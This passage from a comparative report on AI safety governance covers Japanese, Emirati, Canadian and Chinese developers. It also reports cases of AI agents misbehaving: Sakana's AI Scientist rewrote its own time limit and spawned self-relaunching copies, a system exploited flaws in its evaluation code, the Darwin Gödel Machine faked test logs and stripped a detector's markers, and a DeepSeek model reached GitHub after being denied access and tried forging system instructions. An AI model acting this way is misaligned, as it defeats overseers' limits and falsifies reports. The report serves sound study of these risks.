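
Preferred Networks wrote in one answer that it was considering red-teaming and in two others that it carries out such tests "as necessary". The answers may differ because the company has tested some products but not its language models. The OECD doesn't edit the reports, so it did not ask the company to clarify. The first answer is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company.

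NTT, SoftBank, NEC and Preferred Networks acknowledged in their reports that they had no programme to reward people who report flaws, a practice that the Seoul signatories endorsed. NTT thought rewards might work for large consumer services.

### Use or capability

The form's first question is how a company classifies risk. NTT answered that it sorts intended uses into unacceptable, high and limited risk, with definitions based on the European Union's AI Act and Japan's voluntary guidelines for business. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead starts with the severe harms a model could help cause, regardless of its intended use.

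If a company used the same language model to help doctors choose treatments and to answer questions about phone bills, a scheme like NTT's would probably rate the medical product as high risk and the phone assistant as limited risk. This makes sense if the concern is wrong answers, because a mistaken dose does more harm than a mistaken bill. But, like Naver's first release table, such a scheme can treat the same dangerous knowledge differently depending on the product. Under OpenAI's approach, testers would look for that knowledge in the model itself, but they would learn little about whether the model is good enough for a hospital.

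SoftBank also considers a service's number of users and revenue. These are reasonable measures of how many people a faulty service would affect, but a dangerous tool might have few users and earn little.

### Why the answers are so uneven

Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 companies to report, including seven Japanese companies and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. Many were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. Some didn't know whether to describe a particular model or the whole company.

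NTT's report shows that confusion. NTT develops its own language models, called tsuzumi, but wrote that its systems use existing models which it does not train further. It seems to have answered as a provider of systems that search a customer's documents. NTT also wrote that it had not yet issued a transparency report, in a document titled "Transparency Report".

A report's length is a poor guide to its quality. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages and OpenAI's at 30, while the seven Japanese companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed each filed between 12 and 18 pages. Anthropic filed ten pages, though it had published a long safety framework elsewhere.

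Many of the Japanese companies sell mainly to other businesses and are used to explaining their systems in private. Preferred Networks doesn't disclose test results unless a contract requires it, and NEC keeps its detailed governance rules confidential. Their customers may therefore know about tests that the public reports omit.

The interviewees had different readers in mind, including regulators, customers, shareholders and their own colleagues. Several found that filling in the form helped departments coordinate, a benefit even if nobody outside the company reads the result. When the researchers presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues share the concern that crude scores could drive companies away, and would rather give companies credit for being open by reporting.

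Their concern is reasonable for a voluntary system, but if readers don't compare the reports, companies have little reason to improve vague answers. A company would then get the same credit for a paragraph about its values as for a careful account of its tests.

### The AI Promotion Act and the AI Safety Institute

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Much of the Act encourages AI research and adoption. Companies that develop or use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no fines for those that don't. It does not require companies to have a safety framework, or to run safety tests or file anything before releasing a model.

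The government can investigate cases where improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. It must also draw up guidelines in line with international norms, which could bring the Hiroshima code into Japanese policy. However, a company that ignored the OECD's questionnaire would not break the Act.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, advises companies but does not license or punish them. It has published a red-teaming guide, open-source software for running evaluations, and an evaluation guide that covers subjects such as harmful output, misinformation, fairness and privacy. Slides from the University of Tokyo (2025) propose that the institute also help companies write their Hiroshima reports, with templates and advice before and after they file. Under this proposal, journalists, academics, civil society and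 the market would be responsible for catching false claims.

In a joint exercise published in 2025, the institute and several foreign counterparts tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Japanese, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. This finding is useful to a Japanese company choosing a foreign model, but the exercise provides no evidence about how NTT or SoftBank tests its own models before release, because both tested models were already public and neither was Japanese.

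### Sakana AI

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up co-founded by former Google researchers in 2023, does not appear in the OECD's list of reports, but it has produced some of the most concrete Japanese evidence about loss of control. Its August 2024 paper, *The AI Scientist*, describes a system that proposes a machine-learning idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and drafts a paper on the results.

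The researchers had limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that relaunched the program, and the copies multiplied until a person intervened. A third run used nearly a terabyte of storage for the data it saved.

The system could edit the code that contained the time limit, and changing one number was an easy way to stop the error, so its behavior can be explained without any desire to escape. But an operator who relies on that limit has still lost a safeguard. The researchers recommended running the system in an isolated container, with restricted internet access and a cap on storage. Those controls are more dependable because they lie outside the code that the system can rewrite.

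Sakana has since published similar findings about other systems. In February 2025 it announced an AI system that made code for graphics chips run much faster. Outside users found that some of the gains were false, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. Three months later, Sakana and researchers at the University of British Columbia described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. In one case the agent produced a fake log of software tests it had never run. The researchers then added a detector for such fabrication, and a later version of the agent removed the markers the detector depended on. The researchers ran the experiments in isolated environments and kept a record of each change, which let them trace what had happened.

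These publications describe failures more fully than the five company reports do. They also suggest that Sakana does its safety work, like its research, one experiment at a time. A paper that recommends isolating one system does not commit the company to isolating the next, or to withholding a product that misbehaves.

### A different norm, or weaker models?

Japanese companies may write little about severe risks because their models are too weak to pose them. NTT (2026) designed tsuzumi 2 to process Japanese business documents on a single graphics chip. Preferred Networks' PLaMo-100B has 100 billion parameters, no more than a twentieth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but NTT probably doesn't need a detailed plan for the risk of tsuzumi designing a pathogen.

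The weakness of the companies' models does not seem to be the whole explanation. In its answers on classifying risk or testing models, none of the five wrote that its models fell far short of a dangerous level and also said when it would check again. They described other concerns. Fujitsu treats AI risks as quality issues and handles them through the process it uses for its other products. On its website, SoftBank singles out misinformation, bias and privacy.

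Some evidence points to a norm of treating safety as product quality, but the norm is neither uniform nor especially Japanese. NTT and SoftBank took their risk levels partly from the European Union's AI Act, and Fujitsu relied on European ethics guidelines. NEC defines AI safety as making AI work as intended and preventing harm to people and the environment, a definition broad enough to include a pandemic. Slides from Preferred Networks (2025) list the misuse of expert knowledge and the use of AI for crime among the company's concerns.

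NTT's tsuzumi models are probably too weak to need a biological-weapons threshold. But a company with weak models still has reason to address loss of control in agents, because it can build agents on another company's models. Sakana's AI Scientist, for example, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and it tried to change a time limit that Sakana had set.

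## The United Arab Emirates and Canada: G42, TII and Cohere

Unlike the large Japanese companies, two developers in Abu Dhabi and one in Toronto signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The technology group G42 and the Canadian start-up Cohere published their safety frameworks five days apart in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. G42 set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, while Cohere argued that a company selling to businesses should concentrate on more ordinary harms. The third signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), builds the open-weight Falcon models.

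### How G42's thresholds work

A model reaches G42's biological threshold if it can help a beginner develop a biological weapon or help design a new one with much greater potential for damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" and cause critical damage. Because unsecured targets count, a model like Kimi K3, which once completed a simulated attack on a company network, might come close to the cyber threshold, depending largely on what counts as critical damage.

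In its press release, G42 (2025) also mentioned thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". But G42's summary of the framework describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as potential future additions, and METR lists only biology and cyberattacks among the risks it covers. The press release therefore seems to overstate what the framework covers.

G42 tests for these capabilities in two stages. It first runs public and in-house benchmarks. If its model does worse on the public ones than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its model is below it too. Otherwise, if G42 can't rule out a dangerous ability from the first results, it runs more detailed tests.

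For example, suppose a G42 model scores 45% on a biology benchmark where an older American model scored 60%, and evaluators had concluded that the American model could not help a novice build a weapon. G42 could then skip the detailed biology tests. This saves a company with weaker models a lot of work and gives it a reason to reassess the risk when its scores rise.

The shortcut is less reliable for a model that G42 has trained for a specialised task, because such a model could do badly on a general biology benchmark and still be good at designing proteins. G42 acknowledges that researchers have done less work on evaluating biological design tools and says it needs to develop new measures for them. The shortcut also requires a clearly safe model for comparison, which may have to be an increasingly old one as leading models become more capable.

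In the detailed tests, G42 plans to use fine-tuning, careful prompting and software tools to get past refusals and find out what the model can do. It may also test models in Arabic or Hindi if it built them for those languages.

### What happens at a threshold

G42's framework has four levels of protection against misuse of a released model and four levels of security for the model's weights. The table combines METR's quotations from the framework with G42's summary.

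| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for models with minimal hazards | No special measures; open release is possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful attacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain them |
| 3 | Safeguards withstand sophisticated jailbreaks | Security withstands concerted attempts at theft with state support |
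| 4 | Safeguards withstand jailbreak attempts with state support | Security withstands concerted attempts at theft with state support |

Level 2 is already hard to meet, given how easily FAR.AI bypassed Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. Level 2 also appears to rule out publishing the weights. The open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework is less strict about publication, because it allows a staged release of some models in the yellow zone.

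G42's top two security levels for model weights, levels 3 and 4, are hard to tell apart. Both must stop thieves with state support. G42's summary gives encryption and shared control of access as examples of level 3 measures, but describes level 4 only as "maximum" security.

G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't provide the required protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't secure the weights well enough. Suppose G42's model crosses the biological threshold and its filters work well, but its servers are poorly protected. G42 could keep selling access but would have to stop training. Stopping would keep the weights from becoming more valuable to a thief, but it would not protect the weights G42 already had. Anthropic went further in its policy at the time, promising to delete weights it could not adequately secure by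 other means.

G42 promised at Seoul to set its limits in advance, but it has apparently done so only for the first step. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company will update the framework with a more advanced threshold that requires stronger protection, such as level 3. It would therefore be choosing the next limit just as it had a more capable model to sell.

### Who helped write the framework, and who checks it

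Two non-profits, METR and SaferAI, supported G42's work on its framework. SaferAI is a French organisation that also grades companies' safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its influence may explain why G42's resembles the American ones so closely. By METR's count, G42's framework contains all nine elements that METR looks for, from thresholds to plans for updates. The only other frameworks with all nine are those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR had helped to shape G42's framework, so the full score is not very surprising. The count also doesn't measure how well G42 carries out its plans.

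A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework and reports serious breaches to G42's leadership. When G42 announced the board, its four members were all company executives: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of their main jobs was in training models, but the chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company. He would have a commercial interest in any board decision about Inception's models.

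The outside review G42 promised is weaker than its announcement suggests. G42 advertised "independent audits" in the press release, but the details there are of internal governance audits and annual external reviews "to ensure compliance". Under the framework, as METR quotes it, the annual external review checks whether the framework is adequate and compares G42's practices with industry standards. A reviewer could do both without checking whether G42 had run a particular test or acted on the result.

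G42 gave itself a year to put much of its framework into practice. It planned to set up governance, basic security and capability definitions in the first six months, then expand red-teaming and monitoring in the next six. When G42 published the framework, it still had to build some of the tests and protections described there.

G42 also promised to publish evidence of its progress. It launched the X-Risks Leaderboard alongside the framework, which was to use Inception's test software to measure models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The scores would help readers compare models, but they would show whether a G42 model had reached a threshold only if the company also said which scores met that threshold.

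G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in October 2025. The entry for the frontier framework shares page 22 with the company's generative AI and data policies, and the next section starts on page 23, which leaves little room for a detailed account of evaluations, although other parts of the report may cover them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises part of an international expert report, notes that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed and is difficult for outsiders to verify. G42's promised reviews would help outsiders verify its implementation if the company published the findings.

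### American chips and foreign partners

G42 presents its framework as a way to meet the Seoul commitments and says it also supports the Bletchley Declaration. Neither its press release nor its summary mentions an American requirement.

American interests probably played a part, however. The press release names the American companies Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners. G42 later launched Stargate UAE, a data-centre project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips, so a company that needs them has a reason to show Washington that it can keep its technology secure. G42's precautions against theft by state-backed groups fit that motive.

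They also fit other explanations. American frameworks already included protection against weight theft, and METR helped G42 write its version. Concern about chips doesn't explain the biological threshold nearly as well. A licence or contract that required G42 to adopt particular safety rules would be much stronger evidence of American influence than its list of partners.

TII operates in the same city as G42 and signed the same commitments, but METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks does not include one from TII. This doesn't show how TII tests its Falcon models, but it does mean that G42's framework can't represent Emirati practice as a whole. G42's rules would also be awkward for TII, which publishes its models' weights, because they seem to allow open release only for models with minimal hazards. TII could argue that Falcon meets that condition, and could support the claim with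 little effort by comparing Falcon with a stronger model already known to be safe, as G42 does.

### Cohere's case for ordinary harms

Cohere sells language models to businesses, which use them to search company documents, summarise contracts and answer customers. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) argues that how dangerous a model is depends heavily on who uses it and what it is connected to. The company rates the likelihood and severity of four example harms in business use.

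| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summaries of job applications disadvantage a group | High | High |
| Insecure code | A company's programmers add a vulnerability by accident | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Someone asks a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone asks for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

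Cohere rates the two malicious uses as unlikely because businesses usually control how their staff use internal tools. It acknowledges that the same model would have a different risk profile in a public chatbot.

Cohere says it doesn't use thresholds for catastrophic risks because it thinks the studies behind them are immature and many lack a clear account of how a capability would lead to harm. It says research on biological weapons, for instance, had looked mainly at access to information and neglected the other steps needed to make a weapon. Cohere also objects that researchers had not systematically compared language models with other sources, such as the internet. It prefers to base its decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

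This approach has much in its favour. A hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly can hurt thousands of people without crossing any threshold in G42's framework. Cohere also tests for needless refusals, such as declining to summarise non-English job applications more often than English ones. A company that focused only on pandemic risks could easily miss these problems.

### Capability or intended customer

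A model's abilities do not change when the seller describes its customers as businesses. If a model can write effective malware, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password can ask for it. Employers' controls reduce the risk, but they vary between companies, and a seller can't assume that they all work.

A "low" likelihood of misuse can also mislead when many people have access. Suppose 1,000 companies each give a model to 1,000 employees, and one employee in 100,000 would use it for a serious crime. Misuse would be very unlikely at any one company, but about ten of the million users would attempt it. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much the model could help them, which capability tests try to measure.

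Cohere's models also reach people outside its private business deployments. Its framework says many users start with its API, and the company's website later advertised Command A+, its most powerful language model at the time, as "available open-source". An employer's rules offer no protection when someone downloads a model at home, so Cohere would need to assess an openly released model under conditions closer to home use, even if most of its revenue came from banks and governments.

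Cohere's objection about comparing models with the internet is easier to meet than the company suggests. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, considers how much a model helps people with limited expertise "compared to other available resources". Amazon's threshold for weapons similarly counts only help beyond existing research and tools, such as internet search. Testers may still measure the difference badly, but these definitions include the comparison Cohere wants.

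The Frontier Model Forum partly supports Cohere's position. It says capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds but reflect the eventual risk less directly. A sensible company would therefore test both the capability and the setting. It could first test whether a model can build a working attack, then consider which customers will have access and what protections they use. Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell AI to businesses, have both adopted capability thresholds.

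Cohere's argument was stronger in early 2025 than it is now, at least for cyberattacks. The 2026 break-ins by American companies' models make it hard to treat automated hacking as speculative, though they don't show that Cohere's models could do the same. The question is less settled for biological weapons.

### Cohere's test for releasing a model

Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched. It calls this condition for release its "bright line", and investigates and fixes any declines it finds.

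This is a useful check against accidental damage, but its value depends on what Cohere measures. Suppose an old model refuses 95% of requests for malware and writes poor code when it complies, while a new model also refuses 95% but writes code that works. A test of refusals would show no regression even though the new model is more dangerous. Cohere would notice the change only if it also measured how useful the harmful answers were.

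Small declines could also accumulate. If the refusal rate fell by one percentage point with each release and Cohere considered each drop insignificant, ten releases would lower it from 95% to 85%. The company tracks some red-teaming results over time, which may catch this, but a fixed minimum refusal rate would be more dependable.

Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, who should understand the test results well. But chief scientists usually also want their company's models released. G42 puts a board of risk and legal staff in charge of its framework, which gives some distance from the people developing the models, though the board is still internal. Cohere's customers can run further tests before they launch a product.

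After launch, Cohere watches for abuse where it can see how people use a model, and can cut off abusers' accounts. In private deployments it has no access to customers' data, so the customers must do the monitoring. This helps a hospital keep its records confidential, but it also means Cohere may never learn that someone has used its model for an attack.

METR found four of its nine elements in Cohere's framework: protection of the weights, safeguards after release, accountability and plans for updates. METR did not count the release condition as a promise to halt deployment, presumably because it does not concern a dangerous capability. Cohere's security measures have received more outside attention. The company commissions independent attempts to break into its software before major releases. In May 2026 it announced a FedRAMP High authorisation, obtained through the platform of another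 company, Second Front Systems. This US government security approval lets federal agencies use Cohere's models. FedRAMP concerns the security of cloud services, so the approval supports Cohere's claims about protecting data but not its views on catastrophic misuse.

Those American customers make Cohere harder to classify. Digital Watch's *Cohere secures $500m funding to expand secure enterprise AI* describes it as a Toronto company and names AMD, Nvidia and Salesforce among its investors. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British one, reviewed Cohere's framework. Cohere is based in Canada, but much of its money and advice comes from the United States and Britain, whose laboratories are usually the basis for comparison.

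### Israel, India and Singapore

AI21 Labs in Israel, Sarvam in India and Singapore's public programme for South-East Asian language models were not among the first sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. METR's December 2025 list includes no framework from any of the three. Both lists cover only one kind of promise or framework, so they do not show what these developers test or what they report in the papers accompanying their models.

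## Safety research: who does it and who publishes it

AI safety work includes research as well as testing products before release. Researchers study how to detect deception, make refusals harder to remove and work out what happens inside a model, often with no product to launch. In China, universities and state-backed institutes publish much of this research. The companies behind the best-known models publish a lot about how they train them, but much less about the risks those models pose.

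### Counting the papers

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted an average of six papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60 a month, according to the podcast notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), whose host, Nathan Labenz, had just spent two weeks in China. The notes describe a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023, but the rise from Concordia AI's own figure of six is eight- to tenfold.

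Labenz estimates that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. That range is too wide to show whether China publishes about as many or far fewer. Sakana's papers and KT's work with Korea University show that Japanese and Korean researchers publish on safety, but no comparable count is known for Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

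Concordia AI counts preprints and published papers if Chinese authors made a substantial contribution and the subject is large models or AI for scientific research. Excluding work on smaller models particularly lowers the total for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because researchers often use small models for it. Concordia AI also excludes much security research, such as work on protecting model weights from theft, but includes research on jailbreaks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Unpublished company research isn't counted. A minor preprint counts as much as a major discovery, and the totals don't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research is growing or safety research is just growing along with the field.

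In 2024 the most common subject was alignment, or getting models to behave as people intend. Other work was closer to security. For example, researchers at Peking University and WeChat planted backdoors in AI agents that shop online. Tianjin University built a test that covers power-seeking and self-awareness. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony, so a single benchmark can be hard to classify as either "Western" safety or *anquan*.

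The more recent papers that Labenz lists cover deception, models that copy themselves, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Many closely resemble work by American and British groups. Labenz chose the papers to argue that Chinese researchers share American concerns, so the papers may not be typical.

### Universities, state institutes and companies

Concordia AI identified the leading groups for its 2024 report by looking at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the research. A group qualified if one such author had at least three papers in the database. This method favours professors who publish often over teams that spend years on one project.

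Eleven groups qualified. At least seven were in universities, including two or more each at Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, also qualified. The company teams included ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia. Neither is good evidence that Chinese companies do safety research in China, because ByteDance's relevant researchers worked in the United States and Microsoft is an American company.

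Universities matter so much partly because independent groups in China have little funding. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, mostly from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Chinese law puts charities under Communist Party leadership and requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved partner. The article estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and finds almost no equivalent for independent Chinese groups. A young researcher who wants to spend years on an idea that no government or company cares about can join a small non-profit in the United States, but would probably need a university post or a job at a state institute in China.

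This may also affect what researchers study, because a professor can more easily justify a subject that foreign laboratories have already made respectable. That would fit the resemblance Labenz noticed.

The state-backed institutes, too, have priorities other than safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk, but it also builds models, as does the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Safety is only one of CAICT's many jobs.

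### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it does not appear to run its own tests. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations, launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name means roughly "China AI development and safety research network", and "network" is more accurate than "association".

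The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, which is also under the industry ministry, is a less obvious member because it has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it provides administrative support or represents industry's interests.

CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions of severe AI risks. It also advises the government, to which some of its leading figures have good access. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, CnAISDA hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI.

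CnAISDA's contact address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. A foreign official who wants to discuss catastrophic risks with Chinese experts could start with CnAISDA, but would have to ask CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory for test results. Canada, France and India also built their AI safety institutes from existing organisations.

### Two accounts of the 2026 Shanghai conference

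*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two impressions of Chinese safety work that seem to conflict. The report comes from the Asia Society, an American organisation, and draws on the July 2026 World AI Conference.

Alvin Wang Graylin found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. They follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

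Paul Triolo saw a maturing network of Chinese organisations that evaluate models, set standards and study severe risks. He thought foreigners had been wrong to look for a single safety institute, because the work is divided among several bodies.

| Organisation | Type | Role in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed institute | Builds test software, including the OpenCompass platform |
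| Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | University institute | Works on international evaluation standards |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Institute under the city government | Studies catastrophic risks and agents' autonomy |
| CAICT | Industry ministry institute | Runs benchmarks and tests companies' models |
| TC260 | National standards committee | Writes safety standards |

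Graylin was mostly describing companies and Triolo mostly institutes, so both can be right. Graylin notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions. Triolo acknowledges there is little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The institutes could therefore become very good at testing without changing how companies decide whether to launch a model.

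Both accounts have limits as evidence. Graylin relied heavily on private conversations with people he doesn't name, and Triolo relied partly on what institutes presented at a government showcase, where they had an incentive to look impressive. Independent evidence supports at least Triolo's claim that Chinese evaluators now publish results. Concordia AI, which isn't on his list, runs a public monitor that compared 47 Chinese and foreign models in 2026 on risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

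People also carry ideas between these organisations. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. If companies treat safety as compliance, adding a risk to a standard may change their behaviour more than publishing another paper about it.

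### Open models, few published risk assessments

Many Chinese companies release their models' weights and describe their training in detail, as DeepSeek did for R1. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine at or before launch, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis counted results on anything from toxic language to dangerous capabilities, as long as they applied to a named model.

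The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. It covers about 95 models per company. These presumably include many minor versions, and some predate ChatGPT. A company that tested its best model carefully and said nothing about 20 smaller ones would do badly by this measure. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. The finding of nine results by launch day is harder to excuse, because users need to know about a risk before they install the model.

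Reward hacking is a partial exception to this silence. In a June 2026 paper on how to reward coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is unavoidable when training towards an imperfect goal continues for long enough. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville finds DeepSeek the most forthcoming company. DeepSeek reported that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. MiniMax has written openly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but not about whether its agents try to leave their test environments.

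Even companies with no interest in safety have a reason to study reward hacking, because a model that cheats during training learns the wrong behavior. Measuring whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, however, does not improve the product.

### Explanations for the gap

Some of the people Graylin met argued that companies cut corners on safety tests because American chip controls leave them short of computing power. This is plausible for tests that need a lot of it, such as giving an agent hundreds of attempts at a long cyberattack. But writing down a threshold takes no computing power, and the same companies have enough to run long lists of capability benchmarks and publish the results. Companies that want the controls lifted also have an interest in making this argument.

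Beliefs about advanced AI may also explain why Chinese companies neglect loss of control. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that these companies expect AI to start rapidly improving itself only in the distant future, partly because they have so little computing power. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that American companies debate. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), he suggests that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks. These beliefs don't explain the lack of published tests for cyberattacks, which Chinese models can already help with. Not everyone in the industry shares them, either. Colville reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as the company's goals.

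Commercial need explains why Chinese companies release open models better than it explains why they say little about safety. Graylin found that text models earn little in China, so companies increasingly depend on foreign customers, and free weights are a good way to attract them. Laboratory leaders told him that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, and that Alibaba kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Politics may also play a part. According to AI Under Heaven, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at the 2026 conference, and two days after the conference began, Alibaba announced that Qwen3.8 would be open.

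DeepSeek is a rough test of whether commercial pressure also keeps companies quiet about risk. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so it should feel less of that pressure, and it has been the most open about its agents' misbehaviour. But DeepSeek hasn't published a safety framework either, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

Regulation is probably the best explanation for the missing frameworks. Labenz guesses that companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, and that a company might seem to overstep by publishing its own. The disclosure rules are consistent with this, since companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville reports that Z.ai removed from its website a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and said it would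 publish future findings through state databases.

Regulation may give companies a reason to leave thresholds to the state, but the filing rules don't prohibit them from publishing a framework or test results. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in *Nature*, and Z.ai staff helped write the open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework. Even if the planned mandatory standard for agents requires tests for loss of control, companies may send the results only to the regulator.

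## How the laboratories compare on the same measures

Naver's framework, Z.ai's survey answers and NTT's questionnaire cover different questions, so comparing them doesn't show which company is more careful. Four sources each apply a single measure to laboratories in several countries: a count of published safety frameworks, grades from a panel of experts, a programme of model tests and an index of corporate transparency.

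### Who published a framework

Every company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, so publication rates are easy to compare. The table covers the eight known signatories from outside the United States and Europe.

| Signatory | Country | On METR's December 2025 list | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Yes | Framework with capability thresholds |
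| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Framework without capability thresholds |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | Framework without capability thresholds, replaced in July 2026 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | No | A document called a framework, with no severe risks or thresholds |
| TII | UAE | No | None known |
| Z.ai | China | No | None known |
| MiniMax | China | No | None known |
| 01.AI | China | No | None known |

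METR lists frameworks from three of the eight signatories outside the United States and Europe, or 38%. Ten of the first sixteen signatories were American or European, and METR lists frameworks from seven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It lists none from IBM, Inflection AI or Mistral. MiniMax and 01.AI signed months after the others, and excluding them raises the rate outside the United States and Europe to three in six, or 50%.

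The gap widens if only frameworks with capability thresholds count. Among the eight, only G42's has them, compared with those of at least six of the ten American and European companies. Naver's current document would probably not count at all, because it no longer covers loss of control or biochemical weapons.

Naver nonetheless published the first version of its safety framework in 2024, ahead of most American companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with such frameworks and reports that the number more than doubled during 2025.

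A company can also publish a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* estimates that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%.

Z.ai and Mistral broke the commitment they signed in Seoul by not publishing a safety framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published one either, but they made no such commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories.

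### Grades from a panel of experts

For its summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

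| Company | Overall score | Grade, winter 2025 to summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ to C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ to C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C to C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D to D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
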